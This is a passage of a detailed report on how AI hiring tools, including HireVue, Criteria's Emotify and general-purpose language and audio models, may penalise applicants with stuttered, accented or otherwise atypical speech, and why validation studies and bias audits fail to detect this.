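Criteria's *Emotify Information Brief* (2020) gives some of the evidence for the claim that Emotify suits any role, citing research that links emotional intelligence to performance among supervisors and among hospitality, education and healthcare workers. Criteria's own results are much weaker. Among 931 people, those with higher Emotify scores were slightly less likely to say they experience a lot of conflict at work (a correlation of −0.19). The scores accounted for less than 4% of the variation in their answers,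 and nobody checked whether their colleagues agreed.

In another study, of 770 people, the part of Emotify about managing emotions correlated at −0.13 with the stress section of the Depression, Anxiety and Stress Scale, a questionnaire about psychological distress. People with lower scores on this part tended to report slightly more stress. Criteria presents the correlation as evidence that the test predicts workplace outcomes, but an employer who relied on it would be rejecting some people because they were more likely to be stressed. The brief also cites client case studies but gives no results for disabled people.

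A worker may be able to get the results a job needs without having the trait the test measures. A support worker who can't easily tell from a face that a customer is annoyed can ask whether the answer helped. Neither ADEPT-15 nor Matching Faces would measure that skill, although a work sample could show it. Accommodations are also unlikely to help much. Criteria's *Disability Accommodations* tells applicants to contact the employer, who might allow extra time, but the test would still score them on reading faces.

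### Where the complaints stand

No agency or court appears to have decided whether either test discriminates. The ACLU filed a charge against Aon and the employer with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission in late 2023, on behalf of its client and others in his position. In 2024 Fisher Phillips expected a federal lawsuit to follow. The firm's *AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny* listed the later complaint to the Federal Trade Commission as pending in spring 2025, and no outcome appears to have become public since. As of early December 2026, the California complaint against Criteria was two months old and the department hadn't announced a finding.

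## Do language and speech models make the same mistake?

Instead of using a vendor's questionnaire or a purpose-built scoring model, a recruiter can now paste a transcript into a general-purpose language model, or upload a recording to one that accepts audio, and ask it to rate the candidate's enthusiasm from 1 to 5. These models can make the same mistake as the older systems. In experiments, they have scored some answers lower than others that differed only in phrasing, and some models have responded differently to the same words spoken in a different accent. But hardly anyone has tested how they judge people with speech disabilities.

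### From chosen features to learned associations

In the older kind of system, designers choose what to measure. An engineer who finds that pauses are lowering the scores of people who stutter can delete the pause features and refit the model.

A general-purpose model has no such list to edit. It learns which ways of talking go with which descriptions from training text that includes writing about keen, nervous and capable people. When someone prompts it to rate "enthusiasm", the score depends on those associations. The model may treat repeated words as a sign of low enthusiasm even though nobody chose that rule, and the only easy way to check is to change an answer and see whether the score changes.

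Many people have unfavourable associations with disfluent speech. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić cite research suggesting that interviewers prefer candidates who match their existing idea of a good employee, and argue that fluency is a key part of that idea. A model trained on human writing could acquire the same preference without being trained on labelled interviews. Developers also train models to avoid prejudice, which may weaken the preference, so only experiments can show how much remains.

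### Scores based on transcripts

The clearest experiment concerns hedging, which means softening a statement with phrases such as "I think" or "sort of". Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, prepared good answers to 100 interview questions, mainly for software engineers. They used GPT-4o to write hedged versions with the same information, and seven other models scored both versions on a five-point scale. Direct answers averaged 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61, about 20% lower. (The abstract gives 25.6%, which is roughly the gap as a share of the lower score.) The researchers' software set the threshold for advancing a candidate at 3.0, between the two averages.

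The penalty extended beyond communication to technical understanding. Llama 70B rated 7 of 11 direct interviews as showing at least a basic technical understanding, but only 2 of 11 hedged ones. The models' written explanations were a poor guide to the cause. They cited too little detail in 60 of 66 hedged interviews and 53 of 66 direct ones, although both versions contained the same amount of detail. A recruiter reading such an explanation would probably conclude that the candidate should have said more.

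Kharchenko and colleagues studied gender and included no disabled speakers. But some people who stutter use stock phrases to get started on a difficult word, and someone with word-finding problems after a brain injury may fall back on "sort of". In both cases the hedge comes from the condition, and the speaker may have no doubt about the answer.

It isn't clear that the effect is as strong in ordinary speech. In *Invisible Filters* (Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash rated transcripts of real practice interviews, and the share of hedging words made no detectable difference to the scores. The rewritten answers in the other study may have hedged more than people normally do.

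Rao and colleagues found a large gap between countries. They compared transcripts from 99 job seekers in India with transcripts from 95 in the UK and Ireland, after replacing names, cities and other identifying details with placeholders. Both models rated the Indian transcripts lower for hireability, positive impression and storytelling. Median scores ranged from 2 to 2.75 for the Indian group and from 2.75 to 3.25 for the UK and Ireland group. After the researchers allowed for sentence length, vocabulary, readability and signs of confidence, the UK transcripts still scored 0.44 points higher on hireability and 0.83 higher on storytelling.

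Some of this gap may be deserved. The Indian participants were all students aged 18 to 23, whereas half of the UK group was 30 or older and probably had more work experience to talk about. The study also had no independent measure of how good the answers were, so it is weak evidence of bias, but it suggests where any bias would come from. When the researchers put names back into 50 of the Indian transcripts, varying the implied gender, caste and region, the scores barely changed. The gap must have come from the answers themselves, so hiding the candidate's identity wouldn't close it. Hiding a disability wouldn't help either if the disability affects how the person talks.

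Unlike these two studies, *Towards Smarter Hiring* (Maity, Deroy and Sarkar, 2025) asked models to judge fluency. The models had to score it from 0 for "disfluent" to 5 for "exceptionally fluent", and list every disfluency, in 3,890 transcripts from people practising for interviews in English as a second language. One answer includes the words "playing cricket, playing cricket, travelling, travelling and volunteering". The same prompt also covers conciseness and coherence, so this repetition could lower an applicant's marks two or three times.

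A model that marks this answer down is following its instructions. If the job doesn't need fluent speech, the mistake is in the prompt. Similarly, when a vendor equates liveliness with talking quickly, the mistake is in the vendor's definition. GPT-4 Turbo's scores came close to those of three human resources managers, but the managers had used the same criteria, so their agreement doesn't show whether fluency matters for the job. The fluency score also depends partly on whether the transcription software keeps or removes repetitions.

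### Scores based on recordings

A model that accepts audio can respond to the voice as well as the words. The most relevant test of this is *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), which gave 12 audio models recordings of 406 people reading the same English paragraph. The readers' first languages were Spanish, Arabic, Mandarin, French, Korean and Russian. Each model had five tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or writing a story about an imaginary person. In one task, it acted as a senior human resources manager and reviewed the speaker as a job candidate, covering competence, interaction style, cultural fit and pay.

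The researchers scored how much the answers differed between accents on a scale from 0 to 100. With two groups and two possible answers, the score is the gap in percentage points, so a model that described 60% of one group and 50% of the other as experts would score 10. Averaged over the 12 models, the score was 2.3 for the candidate review and between 8.3 and 12.3 for the other four tasks. In the candidate review, only DeSTA showed a statistically significant difference between accents, and four models scored exactly 0.

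Lin and colleagues warn against reading this result as fairness. Most models described nearly everyone as moderately competent and worth average pay. Since all the speakers read the same words, a fair model should give them all the same review, but so would a model that didn't use the recording. The result can't show which happened, or how the models would rate real answers of varying quality.

None of the groups in the comparison consisted of native English speakers, so a model that marked down every foreign accent by the same amount would have scored 0. In a second set of recordings, with 24 people reading 400 sentences each, the average for candidate reviews was again low, at 2.0, but 7 of the 12 models showed small, statistically significant differences.

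In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) examined how well models help people with different accents. They used voice cloning to produce the same questions in 12 voices, one male and one female for each of six English accents, and collected 2,880 replies from three openly available models. When another AI model rated the replies one at a time, helpfulness did not differ significantly by accent. But in direct comparisons, replies to Eastern European voices won 142 times and lost 192 times. A panel of 18 people also preferred the replies to US voices over those to Eastern European and Chinese ones. Because each accent had only two voices, a peculiarity of one voice or a flaw in the cloning could account for some of these differences.

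The three models named the right accent 19.4% of the time, barely above the 16.7% expected from guessing, and nearly always answered "Mainstream US English". If the differences in helpfulness are real, they arose even though the models could hardly identify the accents. An employer therefore can't rule out a penalty for slurred speech by asking a model whether the speech is slurred.

*From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, separates prejudiced replies from replies that simply fail. Between 15% and 33% of replies matched the question poorly, depending on the model and the speaker's accent and gender, but these differences were not statistically significant. One reply asked a speaker to repeat the question in English, and several participants objected because they had found the speaker easy to understand. In an AI interview, a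 failure like that could unsettle an applicant for the rest of the conversation.

Results for one audio model may not apply to another. In *VoiceBBQ*, Choi, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked two models questions that invite stereotyped answers and varied the voice that described the situation. The speaker's gender and accent affected some of LLaMA-Omni's answers but made almost no difference to Qwen2-Audio's. The study tested only American and British accents.

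### Do audio models use tone of voice?

A model that receives a recording may still rely mostly on the words. *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* (Miller, Chandra and Saligrama, August 2026) tested 11 models as judges of voice assistants. In each test, the model heard a sentence spoken with one of two emotions, such as anger or sadness, and chose which of two replies suited it. The words were the same whichever emotion was used, so a model that ignored tone would be right half the time.

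The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, chose correctly 55.2% of the time, or 65.3% with a prompt to focus on the speaker's emotion and tone. Human listeners, given the same hint, had a median of 63%. Gemini 3 Pro reached 91% when it received both recordings together and had to match them with the two replies. It could evidently tell the tones apart, but often failed to use the difference when judging one recording alone, as an interview scorer normally must.

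These models judged replies rather than people, so the accuracy figures don't transfer directly to hiring. But the study gives a good reason to doubt that an "enthusiasm" score from an audio model reflects the voice at all. If the model is mainly scoring the words, an applicant with a flat voice may avoid a penalty. A prompt telling the model to pay attention to tone could remove that accidental protection. A model that fails to use tone may still be influenced by the voice in other ways, since other experiments have found that accent can change a model's answers.

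### The missing tests

No published study appears to have tested whether language or speech models score job candidates with stuttered, dysarthric or deaf speech differently from other candidates. *The Voice Behind the Words* comes closest in one respect, because half of its spoken questions contained artificial hesitations. But Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues don't report results for those questions separately, and artificial hesitations are a poor substitute for stuttering.

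Research on disabled speech has focused on transcription and turn-taking. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of the field, describes voice assistants that interrupt people with dementia, who may need to pause mid-sentence to plan the rest.

Audio models have also begun to rate dysarthric speech for medical purposes. *Beyond Intelligibility* (Wei, Long et al., 2026) adapted four of them to score features such as monotonous pitch, imprecise consonants and inappropriate silences. A clinician would record a long silence as a symptom, but if a recruiter asked a model to judge the speaker's confidence from the same recording, the silence might count against them. Training a model to recognise these features might help it ignore them when judging an answer, but nobody seems to have tried this.

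No one has run the direct test, so the evidence comes from similar cases. The hedging experiment makes it fairly likely that some models would penalise a transcript full of repetitions, but it doesn't show how large the penalty would be. The evidence on recordings is too indirect to support a similar conclusion.

### When the model knows about the disability

A model can also treat disabled applicants unfairly when its input mentions their disability, for example in an answer on an application form, but that is a separate problem. An employer can remove the answer before the model processes the form, but can't remove a stutter from a recording. A model might score applicants more cautiously when the word "disability" appears and still mark down the pauses of someone whose disability isn't mentioned.

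Most of the evidence suggests that language models disfavour candidates who state a disability. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) had five small models choose among three candidates for each of 16 occupations. The candidates differed only in what they said about disability: one reported a disability, one reported none, and one declined to answer. All five models chose the candidate without a disability most often. Mistral 7B's output described this candidate's "confidence in not having a disability" as a sign of greater self-assurance. Because the models had to choose between otherwise identical candidates, even a slight preference could produce a large gap. The size of the gap is a poor guide to how they would choose between candidates who also differed in other ways.

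In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) had six models of different sizes write 2,820 conversations between two hiring managers about an applicant for a teaching or software job. When the applicant was blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, 99.7% of the conversations contained at least one of eight kinds of harmful language. For example, some managers doubted that a blind teacher could control a class, while others expected an autistic programmer to write flawless code.

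The 99.7% figure needs some care because the categories are broad. They include presenting assistive technology as a way to overcome a disability, or offering help the applicant hadn't asked for. Another AI model applied most of the labels, and it flagged 26 of the 60 conversations (43.3%) about applicants with no stated identity. The study also measured what the imaginary managers said, which may differ from whom a model would select.

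Both studies give applicants a reason not to disclose a disability. But disclosure might help in a scored interview by explaining pauses or a still face to the model. Neither study tested this, because both used written candidate profiles, with no interview answers for a model to misread.

### How old are the models?

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have replaced all their models that appear in these studies. The most recent of the replaced models are Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, both from late 2025.

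| Study | Models tested | What the models judged |
|---|---|---|
| Kharchenko and colleagues | Seven, including Llama 3.3 70B and Phi-4 | Candidates, from written answers |
| Rao and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Candidates, from transcripts |
| Maity and colleagues | Nine, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 | Candidates, from transcripts |
| Lin and colleagues | Twelve, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Speakers, as candidates in one task of five |
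| Miller and colleagues | Eleven, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4o | Replies from voice assistants |
| Kamruzzaman and Kim | Five, including GPT-4o mini | Candidates, from short profiles |
| Phutane and colleagues | Six, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 | Candidates, from short profiles |

Newer models may be less biased, but they may also detect more in a voice, so it's hard to predict whether the problem has shrunk. Some of the older results still matter in practice because anyone can keep running an openly available model such as Llama, and a vendor that built its product on one in 2025 may still be using that model.

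### What should a model do when asked?

Suppose a delivery firm asks a model to rate the enthusiasm of an applicant who stutters. The applicant explains in detail how they reorganised a delivery round, but the recording has long silences and the transcript repeats several words. The model could return a 2 out of 5. The firm could then rank the applicant by that score, with no sign that the silences had lowered it.

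When assessing a trait such as competence, the model would do better to separate content from delivery. It could rate the applicant's plan against the firm's criteria and note separately that the recording contains long silences of unknown cause. Someone at the firm could then decide whether the silences matter for the job.

This works less well for enthusiasm. Without the voice, the pace and the face, a single answer contains little evidence of how much someone wants a job. The model should say that the recording isn't enough to rate enthusiasm, and perhaps suggest assessing something the job needs. It should do this for every applicant. If it declined only when speech sounded unusual, disabled applicants would be the ones without a score, and hiring software might treat a missing score as a zero.

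The models in these studies generally answered anyway, although none of the studies set out to test whether they would decline. Rao and colleagues asked two models to rate the statement that an interviewee "looked competent", and both did so from a transcript, which contains no information about how anyone looked. In *VIBE*, most models chose average competence and average pay for people who had only read a set paragraph aloud. An employer can't tell these average ratings from real assessments, and however cautious they may seem, they lead to rejection if the cut-off is above average.

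AI companies' published rules partly address this problem. OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, prohibit customers from inferring people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. That probably covers rating enthusiasm from a voice, but a customer could ask about "communication" instead and get much the same score. The usage policy that Anthropic introduced in June 2024 listed employment decisions as high-risk and required a qualified professional to review them, which helps only if the reviewer can tell what lowered the score.

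Those rules bind customers, but companies can also train the model itself to respond differently. In its August 2024 safety report on GPT-4o, OpenAI described training the model to refuse to judge a speaker's intelligence from their voice and to give only tentative answers about accent. Inferring enthusiasm or competence from how someone sounds raises the same difficulty.

Employers can add their own instructions, but these don't work reliably. Kharchenko and colleagues tried several ways of correcting the hedging penalty, including a prompt that told models to give equally strong answers the same rating whether or not the speaker hedged. The corrections helped some models considerably, but others kept their original bias or became more biased. An employer that tells a model to ignore a stutter would still have to check that it does.

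## Why do validation studies and bias audits miss the problem?

Vendors check their tools, and the better studies find that automated interview scores agree well with trained raters' scores, predict job performance modestly and differ little by sex, race or age. But almost none of this research records who is disabled. A study that did would often include too few disabled people to detect even a severe penalty. If a study treats human ratings as correct, it also can't detect a penalty that the raters themselves applied.

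### The best case for the tools

*Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments* (Liff, Mondragon and colleagues, 2024) provides the most detailed public evidence on a commercial product. Four of the five researchers worked for HireVue. They built models that score 15 competencies, such as adaptability, composure and problem solving, from a transcript, without using the voice or face.

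The training data were about 30,000 answers from people applying for real jobs. Thirty evaluators learned what weak, middling and strong answers look like for each competency, and at least two of them rated each answer. On answers outside its training data, the software's scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the evaluators' average ratings. The research models of personality described earlier reached about 0.40. Because the evaluators agreed only moderately with each other, even perfect software would have reached only about 0.81. Applicants who took the assessment twice, six weeks apart on average, got fairly similar scores (a correlation of 0.72).

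Liff and colleagues also compared scores with job performance for 1,124 workers at five organisations, using measures such as sales revenue, customer surveys and supervisors' ratings. The average correlation was 0.24, meaning that the scores accounted for about 6% of the variation in performance. That is modest, but performance is hard to predict, and the comparable correlation for structured interviews scored by people is 0.32. Four of the five groups worked in call centres, where speaking clearly is plausibly part of the job. The fifth, maintenance workers, had the lowest correlation, at 0.20.

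In HireVue's training data, the largest gap between groups by sex, race or age was 0.14 standard deviations. This was partly because the fitting procedure penalised models for gaps between groups as well as for inaccuracy, which reduced the gaps but made the models slightly less accurate. Employers had not supplied applicants' demographic details for these data, so other software guessed them from a still image of each video. Disability was not one of the characteristics it guessed, and a still image doesn't show a stutter, so the fitting procedure had no measured disability gap to reduce.

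Independent researchers have mostly compared the same few groups. Hickman and colleagues' study of personality scores focused on reliability, validity and whether models still work with new interview questions. The researchers advised organisations to proceed cautiously because some findings were mixed, according to the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology's *Research Brief of Hickman et al.'s (2022) Automated Video Interview Personality Assessments*. In *Beyond traditional interviews* (2024), a model explained 44% of the variation in ratings of interview performance but often widened gender gaps in favour of women. In *Bias and Fairness in Multimodal Machine Learning*, Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021) compared men and women, using more mock interviews than in their other study.

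| Study | Data | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Liff and colleagues | About 30,000 applicants' answers; performance of 1,124 workers | Sex, race, age |
| Hickman and colleagues, on personality | 1,073 mock interviews | Not a main question |
| Hickman and colleagues, on transcription | 1,014 and 414 mock interviews | Sex, race, English as a second language |
| *Beyond traditional interviews* | 710 mock interviews | Age, gender, attractiveness |
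| Booth and colleagues, first study | 511 mock interviews | Gender |
| Booth and colleagues, second study | 733 mock interviews | Gender |

These results are good evidence that the scores carry some information about most applicants, but they provide no evidence either way about applicants who stutter or have a deaf accent.

### Errors that the raters share

Most of these studies evaluate a model mainly by how well it reproduces human ratings, so a model scores better if it copies a mistake the raters all make.

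HireVue's text-only scoring could still reproduce evaluators' bias against disabled applicants, because the evaluators in Liff and colleagues' study watched the videos. They were told to judge only the content of each answer. But if they mistook a stutter for nerves and gave a lower rating for composure, the model could learn part of that reaction from traces in the transcript, such as repeated words.

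Raters seem to react to how people speak. A 2024 meta-analysis by Schulte and colleagues concluded that an accent or dialect may disadvantage job applicants, according to Freie Universität Berlin's *New Meta-Analysis Shows That Having a Dialect or Accent May Disadvantage Applicants*. The researchers recommend structured interviews and judging applicants on the content of their answers, which is close to what HireVue asked its evaluators to do.

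Leong, Roohr and colleagues (2019), in *To Trust, or Not to Trust*, looked for bias in the ratings themselves. They used nearly 1,900 interview answers that five people had already rated. Two other people noted each speaker's sex, race, age, weight, attractiveness and accent, and the room behind them. A model given only these notes could partly predict the ratings. When it classed an answer as above average, it was right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for guessing.

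The test had a serious weakness. Each person answered up to eight questions, and the same people appeared in the training and test data. A combination of details, such as a woman in her forties with a Southern accent and a bare wall behind her, might identify one person whose other ratings were in the training data. Leong and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether the result would hold for new people. The result is a good reason to check for bias in raters, but poor evidence of how large that bias is.

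Vendors can fairly reply that human interviewers would make these mistakes anyway. HireVue argues that people draw conclusions unrelated to the job and bring "idiosyncratic biases", and that automated scoring can improve on them. It probably can for errors that differ between raters. If one evaluator dislikes long answers and another likes them, averaging their ratings removes much of the problem. *Determining systematic differences in human graders for machine learning based automated hiring* (Teodorescu, Ordabayeva and colleagues, 2022) found that software can also correct for some differences between graders if somebody measures them during training. But neither method corrects an error that every grader makes, such as mistaking a stutter for nerves.

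A model can even be better than the labels it was trained on. Hickman, Tay and Woo (2025), in *Are Automated Video Interviews Smart Enough*, trained models on observers' impressions of people's intellect. The models' scores were more strongly related to other relevant measures than the impressions were, probably because individual observers' errors had partly cancelled out. The researchers still recommend checking more than whether a model agrees with the measure it was trained on.

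Testing whether a model agrees with raters equally well in each group also misses the problem because, as in the earlier worked example, a correlation within a group can't reveal a shift that affects everyone in the group equally. In Booth and colleagues' study of 511 interviews, the model's hireability scores correlated with the raters' at 0.43 for women and 0.44 for men, so the model would have easily passed such a test. Yet the raters scored women 0.11 standard deviations higher than men on average, and the model scored them 0.37 higher. The model's scores were less spread out than the raters', which may explain part of the increase.

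The researchers had not given the model anyone's gender, but pitch and other voice features differ between men and women and could reveal it. Pauses and repeated words could reveal a stutter in the same way. In their second study, adding voice and face features to the words made the model only slightly more accurate and increased gender bias. Removing the features that carried the most information about gender reduced the bias but made the model somewhat less accurate. The researchers had to know which participants were women to find those features, so a vendor that doesn't know which applicants stutter can't find and remove the features that reveal stuttering.

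### One impression behind many scores

Separate scores for communication, composure and dependability may largely reflect a single impression, though an employer may think they are three pieces of evidence.

In Liff and colleagues' data, communication scores correlated with the other competencies at 0.74 on average and with composure at 0.83, but with raters' judgements of communication at only 0.66. Some of this overlap is reasonable, since people who are good at one part of a job are often good at others. But the way HireVue built the models also makes overlap more likely. Evaluators rated communication at the same time as the competency each question was about. HireVue then adjusted its language model to predict the communication ratings and used its output in the scores for all 15 competencies.

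An applicant with aphasia, a language difficulty that often follows a stroke, might describe in short, broken sentences how they stopped a machine that was about to injure someone. A low communication score would be understandable, but the same broken sentences may also lower the applicant's safety score, even though the answer describes exactly what the employer wants. Liff and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that someone who communicates poorly in an interview gives raters less information about the other competency being rated, and so probably gets a lower score for it too.

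They also have a reasonable defence, because for 13 of the 15 competencies, the software's score matched the raters' judgement of that competency better than it matched the software's other scores. Interviews scored by people often do worse on this comparison. The overlap between scores is therefore an old problem with interviews, although automation can expose far more applicants to it.

Large language models show a similar pattern. In *The Construct Validity of Automated Written Interview Competency Assessments*, a language model scored 117 people's written answers to 12 questions about collaboration, communication, leadership and critical thinking, and to one neutral question. The competency scores correlated substantially with one another and with the score for the neutral question, which suggests that something general about people's writing affected all the scores. For an applicant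 with dyslexia, that might be spelling or sentence structure.

The researchers then removed the part of each score that the neutral question could predict. The adjusted scores fell into three groups, with communication and leadership combined, and the researchers concluded that the scores do measure real competencies. That is encouraging, though 117 people is a small sample for this kind of analysis. The result supports only the adjusted scores, so an employer that uses the raw ones can't rely on it.

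### Performance data from the people who got the job

Employers usually can't tell whether the low-scoring applicants they rejected would have been good at the work. Those applicants matter most when checking scores against job performance, which should otherwise be a better check than raters' opinions.

One employer in Liff and colleagues' study was an insurance call centre. The researchers had demographic data for about 12,100 applicants but supervisors' performance ratings for only 180 workers, so nobody knows how well the other applicants would have done the job.

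In the earlier worked example with the severe one-point deduction, affected people made up 5% of applicants but only about 1.1% of those who passed, so a study of 180 hires would include about two of them. Because affected applicants had to overcome the deduction to pass, those hired would average about 1.17 standard deviations above the typical applicant in competence, compared with 0.70 for the other hires. Their strong performance would be a sign that the tool scored them too low, but an employer might take it as evidence that the tool worked for disabled people.

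Psychologists test for predictive bias by checking whether people with the same score perform equally well whatever group they belong to. *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation* reports no predictive bias in automated scores for spoken answers in a job simulation. This is reassuring for groups with many hires, but no statistical test is much use for a group with only two.

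Testing current employees avoids studying only people the software selected. Liff and colleagues tested 259 customer service workers, whose interview scores correlated with customer satisfaction at 0.26. But those workers had already passed another hiring process, which may have rejected people with unusual speech. Performance measures can also contain the same error as the interview. If D.K.'s account is right, Intuit's software underestimated how closely she followed her scripts because it couldn't transcribe her accent. An interview tool with the same transcription problem would have underrated her too, and the matching scores would have looked like evidence that both were correct.

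HireVue's researchers reported their results cautiously. They did not correct the correlations for the narrower range of scores among hired people, although that correction normally makes such figures larger. They also called for a study that compares independent human ratings, software scores and job performance. That study would be useful, but it would still need a way to include people who score badly.

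### Too few people to detect a penalty

Suppose an employer with 500 applicants wants to check for bias against disabled applicants. If, for illustration, 5% of them (25 people) have a condition that affects the score and a third of those disclose it, the employer can identify about eight.

Suppose 30% of other applicants pass, and the eight would pass at the same rate if the tool were fair. The probability that all eight fail by chance is

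0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if the probability of getting it by chance is below 0.05. By that standard, no result could lead the employer to conclude that the tool was unfair, even if the tool rejected every disabled applicant the employer knew about. With nine such applicants, the probability of all of them being rejected by chance would fall to 0.040, which would count as significant.

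More disclosure would help a lot if the penalty were severe, but much less if it were mild. The table uses the three deductions from the earlier example. The last column shows how many applicants the employer would need for an 80% chance of detecting the penalty if only a third of affected people disclosed. (The calculations look only for a lower pass rate and treat the 30% as exact.)

| Pass rate of affected applicants | Chance of detection if all 25 disclose | Applicants needed if a third disclose |
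|---|---|---|
| 6.4% | 93% | About 1,100 |
| 15.3% | 45% | About 3,100 |
| 21.9% | 17% | About 11,000 |

Few employers have 11,000 applicants for one kind of job, but a large vendor does across its clients. Liff and colleagues analysed more than 48,000 interviews from 34 organisational samples to see how the competency scores were related. Small numbers are therefore a good excuse for an employer, but a weaker one for a company like HireVue. The vendor's main difficulty is that its clients seldom collect data on disability. US law generally bars employers from asking applicants about disabilities before a job offer, with exceptions that include some voluntary surveys.

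People who disclose a disability may also differ from those who don't. An applicant with severe dysarthria may disclose it to get a different kind of interview, so the software never scores them. Someone with a mild stutter may say nothing and take the standard assessment. In the example, the employer would count the 17 people who didn't disclose as non-disabled. Even with the largest deduction, this would lower the apparent pass rate of non-disabled applicants only from 30% to about 29%, a change too small to notice.

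A larger group can also hide the problem, because disability covers many conditions that affect scores differently. Suppose a vendor has data on 240 applicants who have disclosed a disability. Forty have conditions that affect speech, and 6.4% of them pass. The other 200 have conditions that don't affect the score, such as diabetes or a spinal injury, and 30% of them pass, the same rate as non-disabled applicants. The pass rate for all 240 is about 26%, which is 0.87 of the non-disabled rate and above the usual 0.8 threshold, even though applicants with speech conditions pass at about a fifth of the non-disabled rate.

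The disparity can be even harder to detect when different conditions affect ratings in opposite directions. In an experiment mentioned earlier, autistic people got higher ratings than non-autistic people when raters read transcripts. If 60 of the 200 were autistic and 40% of those 60 passed, the overall ratio would rise to 0.95. Separate results for each condition would reveal the difference, but they would bring back the problem of small groups.

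Leong and colleagues ran into this problem with real data. One of their two coders recorded "facial stigma", presumably a visible difference such as a scar, for 3.1% of the answers and the other recorded it for 1.9%, and they agreed poorly about which ones. The researchers rightly called the result inconclusive, but someone skimming their chart could easily take its zero for facial stigma to mean that faces made no difference.

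### The ORCAA audit of HireVue

When HireVue announced in January 2021 that it was dropping facial analysis, it also published an audit by O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) found that the assessments "work as advertised" on fairness and bias.

The audit covered only HireVue's ready-made assessments for graduates and others early in their careers, not those it built for individual clients. The audited assessments combined recorded interviews with games and ranked the candidates. The employer interviewed those at the top, rejected those at the bottom and had a person review the rest. ORCAA considered validity only in relation to fairness, by asking whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given. The audit therefore couldn't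 detect an error that the reviewers also made.

ORCAA consulted people outside HireVue, including an organisation representing neuro-atypical candidates, which had flagged interview questions that such candidates might misunderstand. Some worried that people with speech disorders might find recording a video disconcerting. HireVue planned to tell candidates more clearly how to ask for an alternative. These steps may well have helped some applicants, but they didn't test whether the scores were right.

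HireVue had compared native and non-native English speakers but had not yet looked at regional accents. It was also working with a transcription company to find out how accents affected scores. ORCAA listed this research as in progress and did not mention deaf accents.

HireVue's treatment of short answers is more worrying. The company had been sending about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because the software found too little to score, for example when a candidate was inaudible or said only "I don't know". Candidates from ethnic minorities gave very short answers more often, so a larger share of their videos went to reviewers. After checking that the training data contained enough short answers, HireVue had the software score them instead. This closed the gap in how often each group went to a reviewer, but it doesn't show that the new scores are correct. A candidate who stutters may keep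 an answer short to avoid blocking, and the new procedure makes it less likely that the video will reach a reviewer who might notice why.

HireVue tested its assessments for adverse impact by race, ethnicity, gender and age. The planned work on disability and religion was "more exploratory" because, according to ORCAA, employers often don't collect that data and it is hard to infer. HireVue had a fairly strict rule for the characteristics it did test. It treated a sample as robust only if it had at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. If a smaller sample produced an impact ratio below 0.8, the company called the result inconclusive and recommended that employers not use the assessment to reject people. The same rule would have required that recommendation for the eight applicants in the example, all of whom failed, but HireVue didn't apply it because it had no disability data.

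ORCAA was open about the audit's limits. It accepted HireVue's word about which improvements the company had made, and it pointed out that HireVue had volunteered for an audit when most companies don't have one. The audit is useful evidence about the risks it examined, but "work as advertised" is not a finding about disabled candidates.

### New York City's bias audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, requires employers to have certain automated hiring tools independently audited and to publish a summary. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law doesn't require a ratio for disability, and it sets no minimum ratio.

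DCI Consulting Group's *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024) is a typical example. It covers applicants for internships and graduate jobs across the country. The software put each applicant in a top, middle or bottom tier, and 84% of men and 83% of women reached at least the middle tier, an impact ratio of 0.98. The ratios for reaching the top tier were less even, at 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.77 for people of two or more races. So the audit can reveal gaps worth investigating in the groups it covers.

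Adding disability to the required list might not change much under the same procedure. DCI analysed a group only if it made up at least 2% of an employer's sample, with at least three people above the threshold and three below it. The eight disclosed applicants in the example would fail both conditions, because they are 1.6% of the 500 and none scored above the threshold. A tool that rejected every disabled applicant would therefore get no impact ratio for disability.

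Such rules are reasonable because ratios for tiny groups can be very misleading. In the same audit, 16 men of two or more races had an average pass rate of 50%, against 79% for white women, the comparison group. Yet the men's impact ratio was 1.67, which seems to show that they did much better. Both figures follow from DCI's method, which averages pass rates and ratios separately across employers because their jobs and applicants differ. With so few people, the two averages can give opposite results.

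DCI notes that several of the city's requirements don't match current professional practice and that it followed them only to comply with the law. HireVue can point out that the audit reports everything the city asks for. Neither company presents the figures as a test of disability bias, but an applicant who sees "bias audit" on an employer's website could easily assume the audit tested for it.

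## When may an employer test for fluency or expressiveness?

Some jobs need clear speech or a warm manner. Drivers have to understand their taxi dispatcher, and a hospice receptionist who seems indifferent does the job badly. An employer filling such a job can fairly argue that fluency or warmth is itself a skill the job requires, so a low score for it isn't a mistake. US disability law accepts this argument, but only for the skill the job needs, which is usually narrower than what the software scores.

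The objection succeeded in a 1989 case. Manuel Fragante, who had moved to Hawaii from the Philippines, got the highest score of 721 people on a written test for a clerk's job at Honolulu's vehicle licensing office. Two interviewers found his accent hard to understand, and the city hired someone else. A federal appeals court upheld the decision because the clerk would spend much of the day answering the public's questions. But the court accepted accent as a reason to reject an applicant only where it interferes materially with the work. The evidence that Fragante's accent would interfere was fairly thin, since it came mainly from a short interview.

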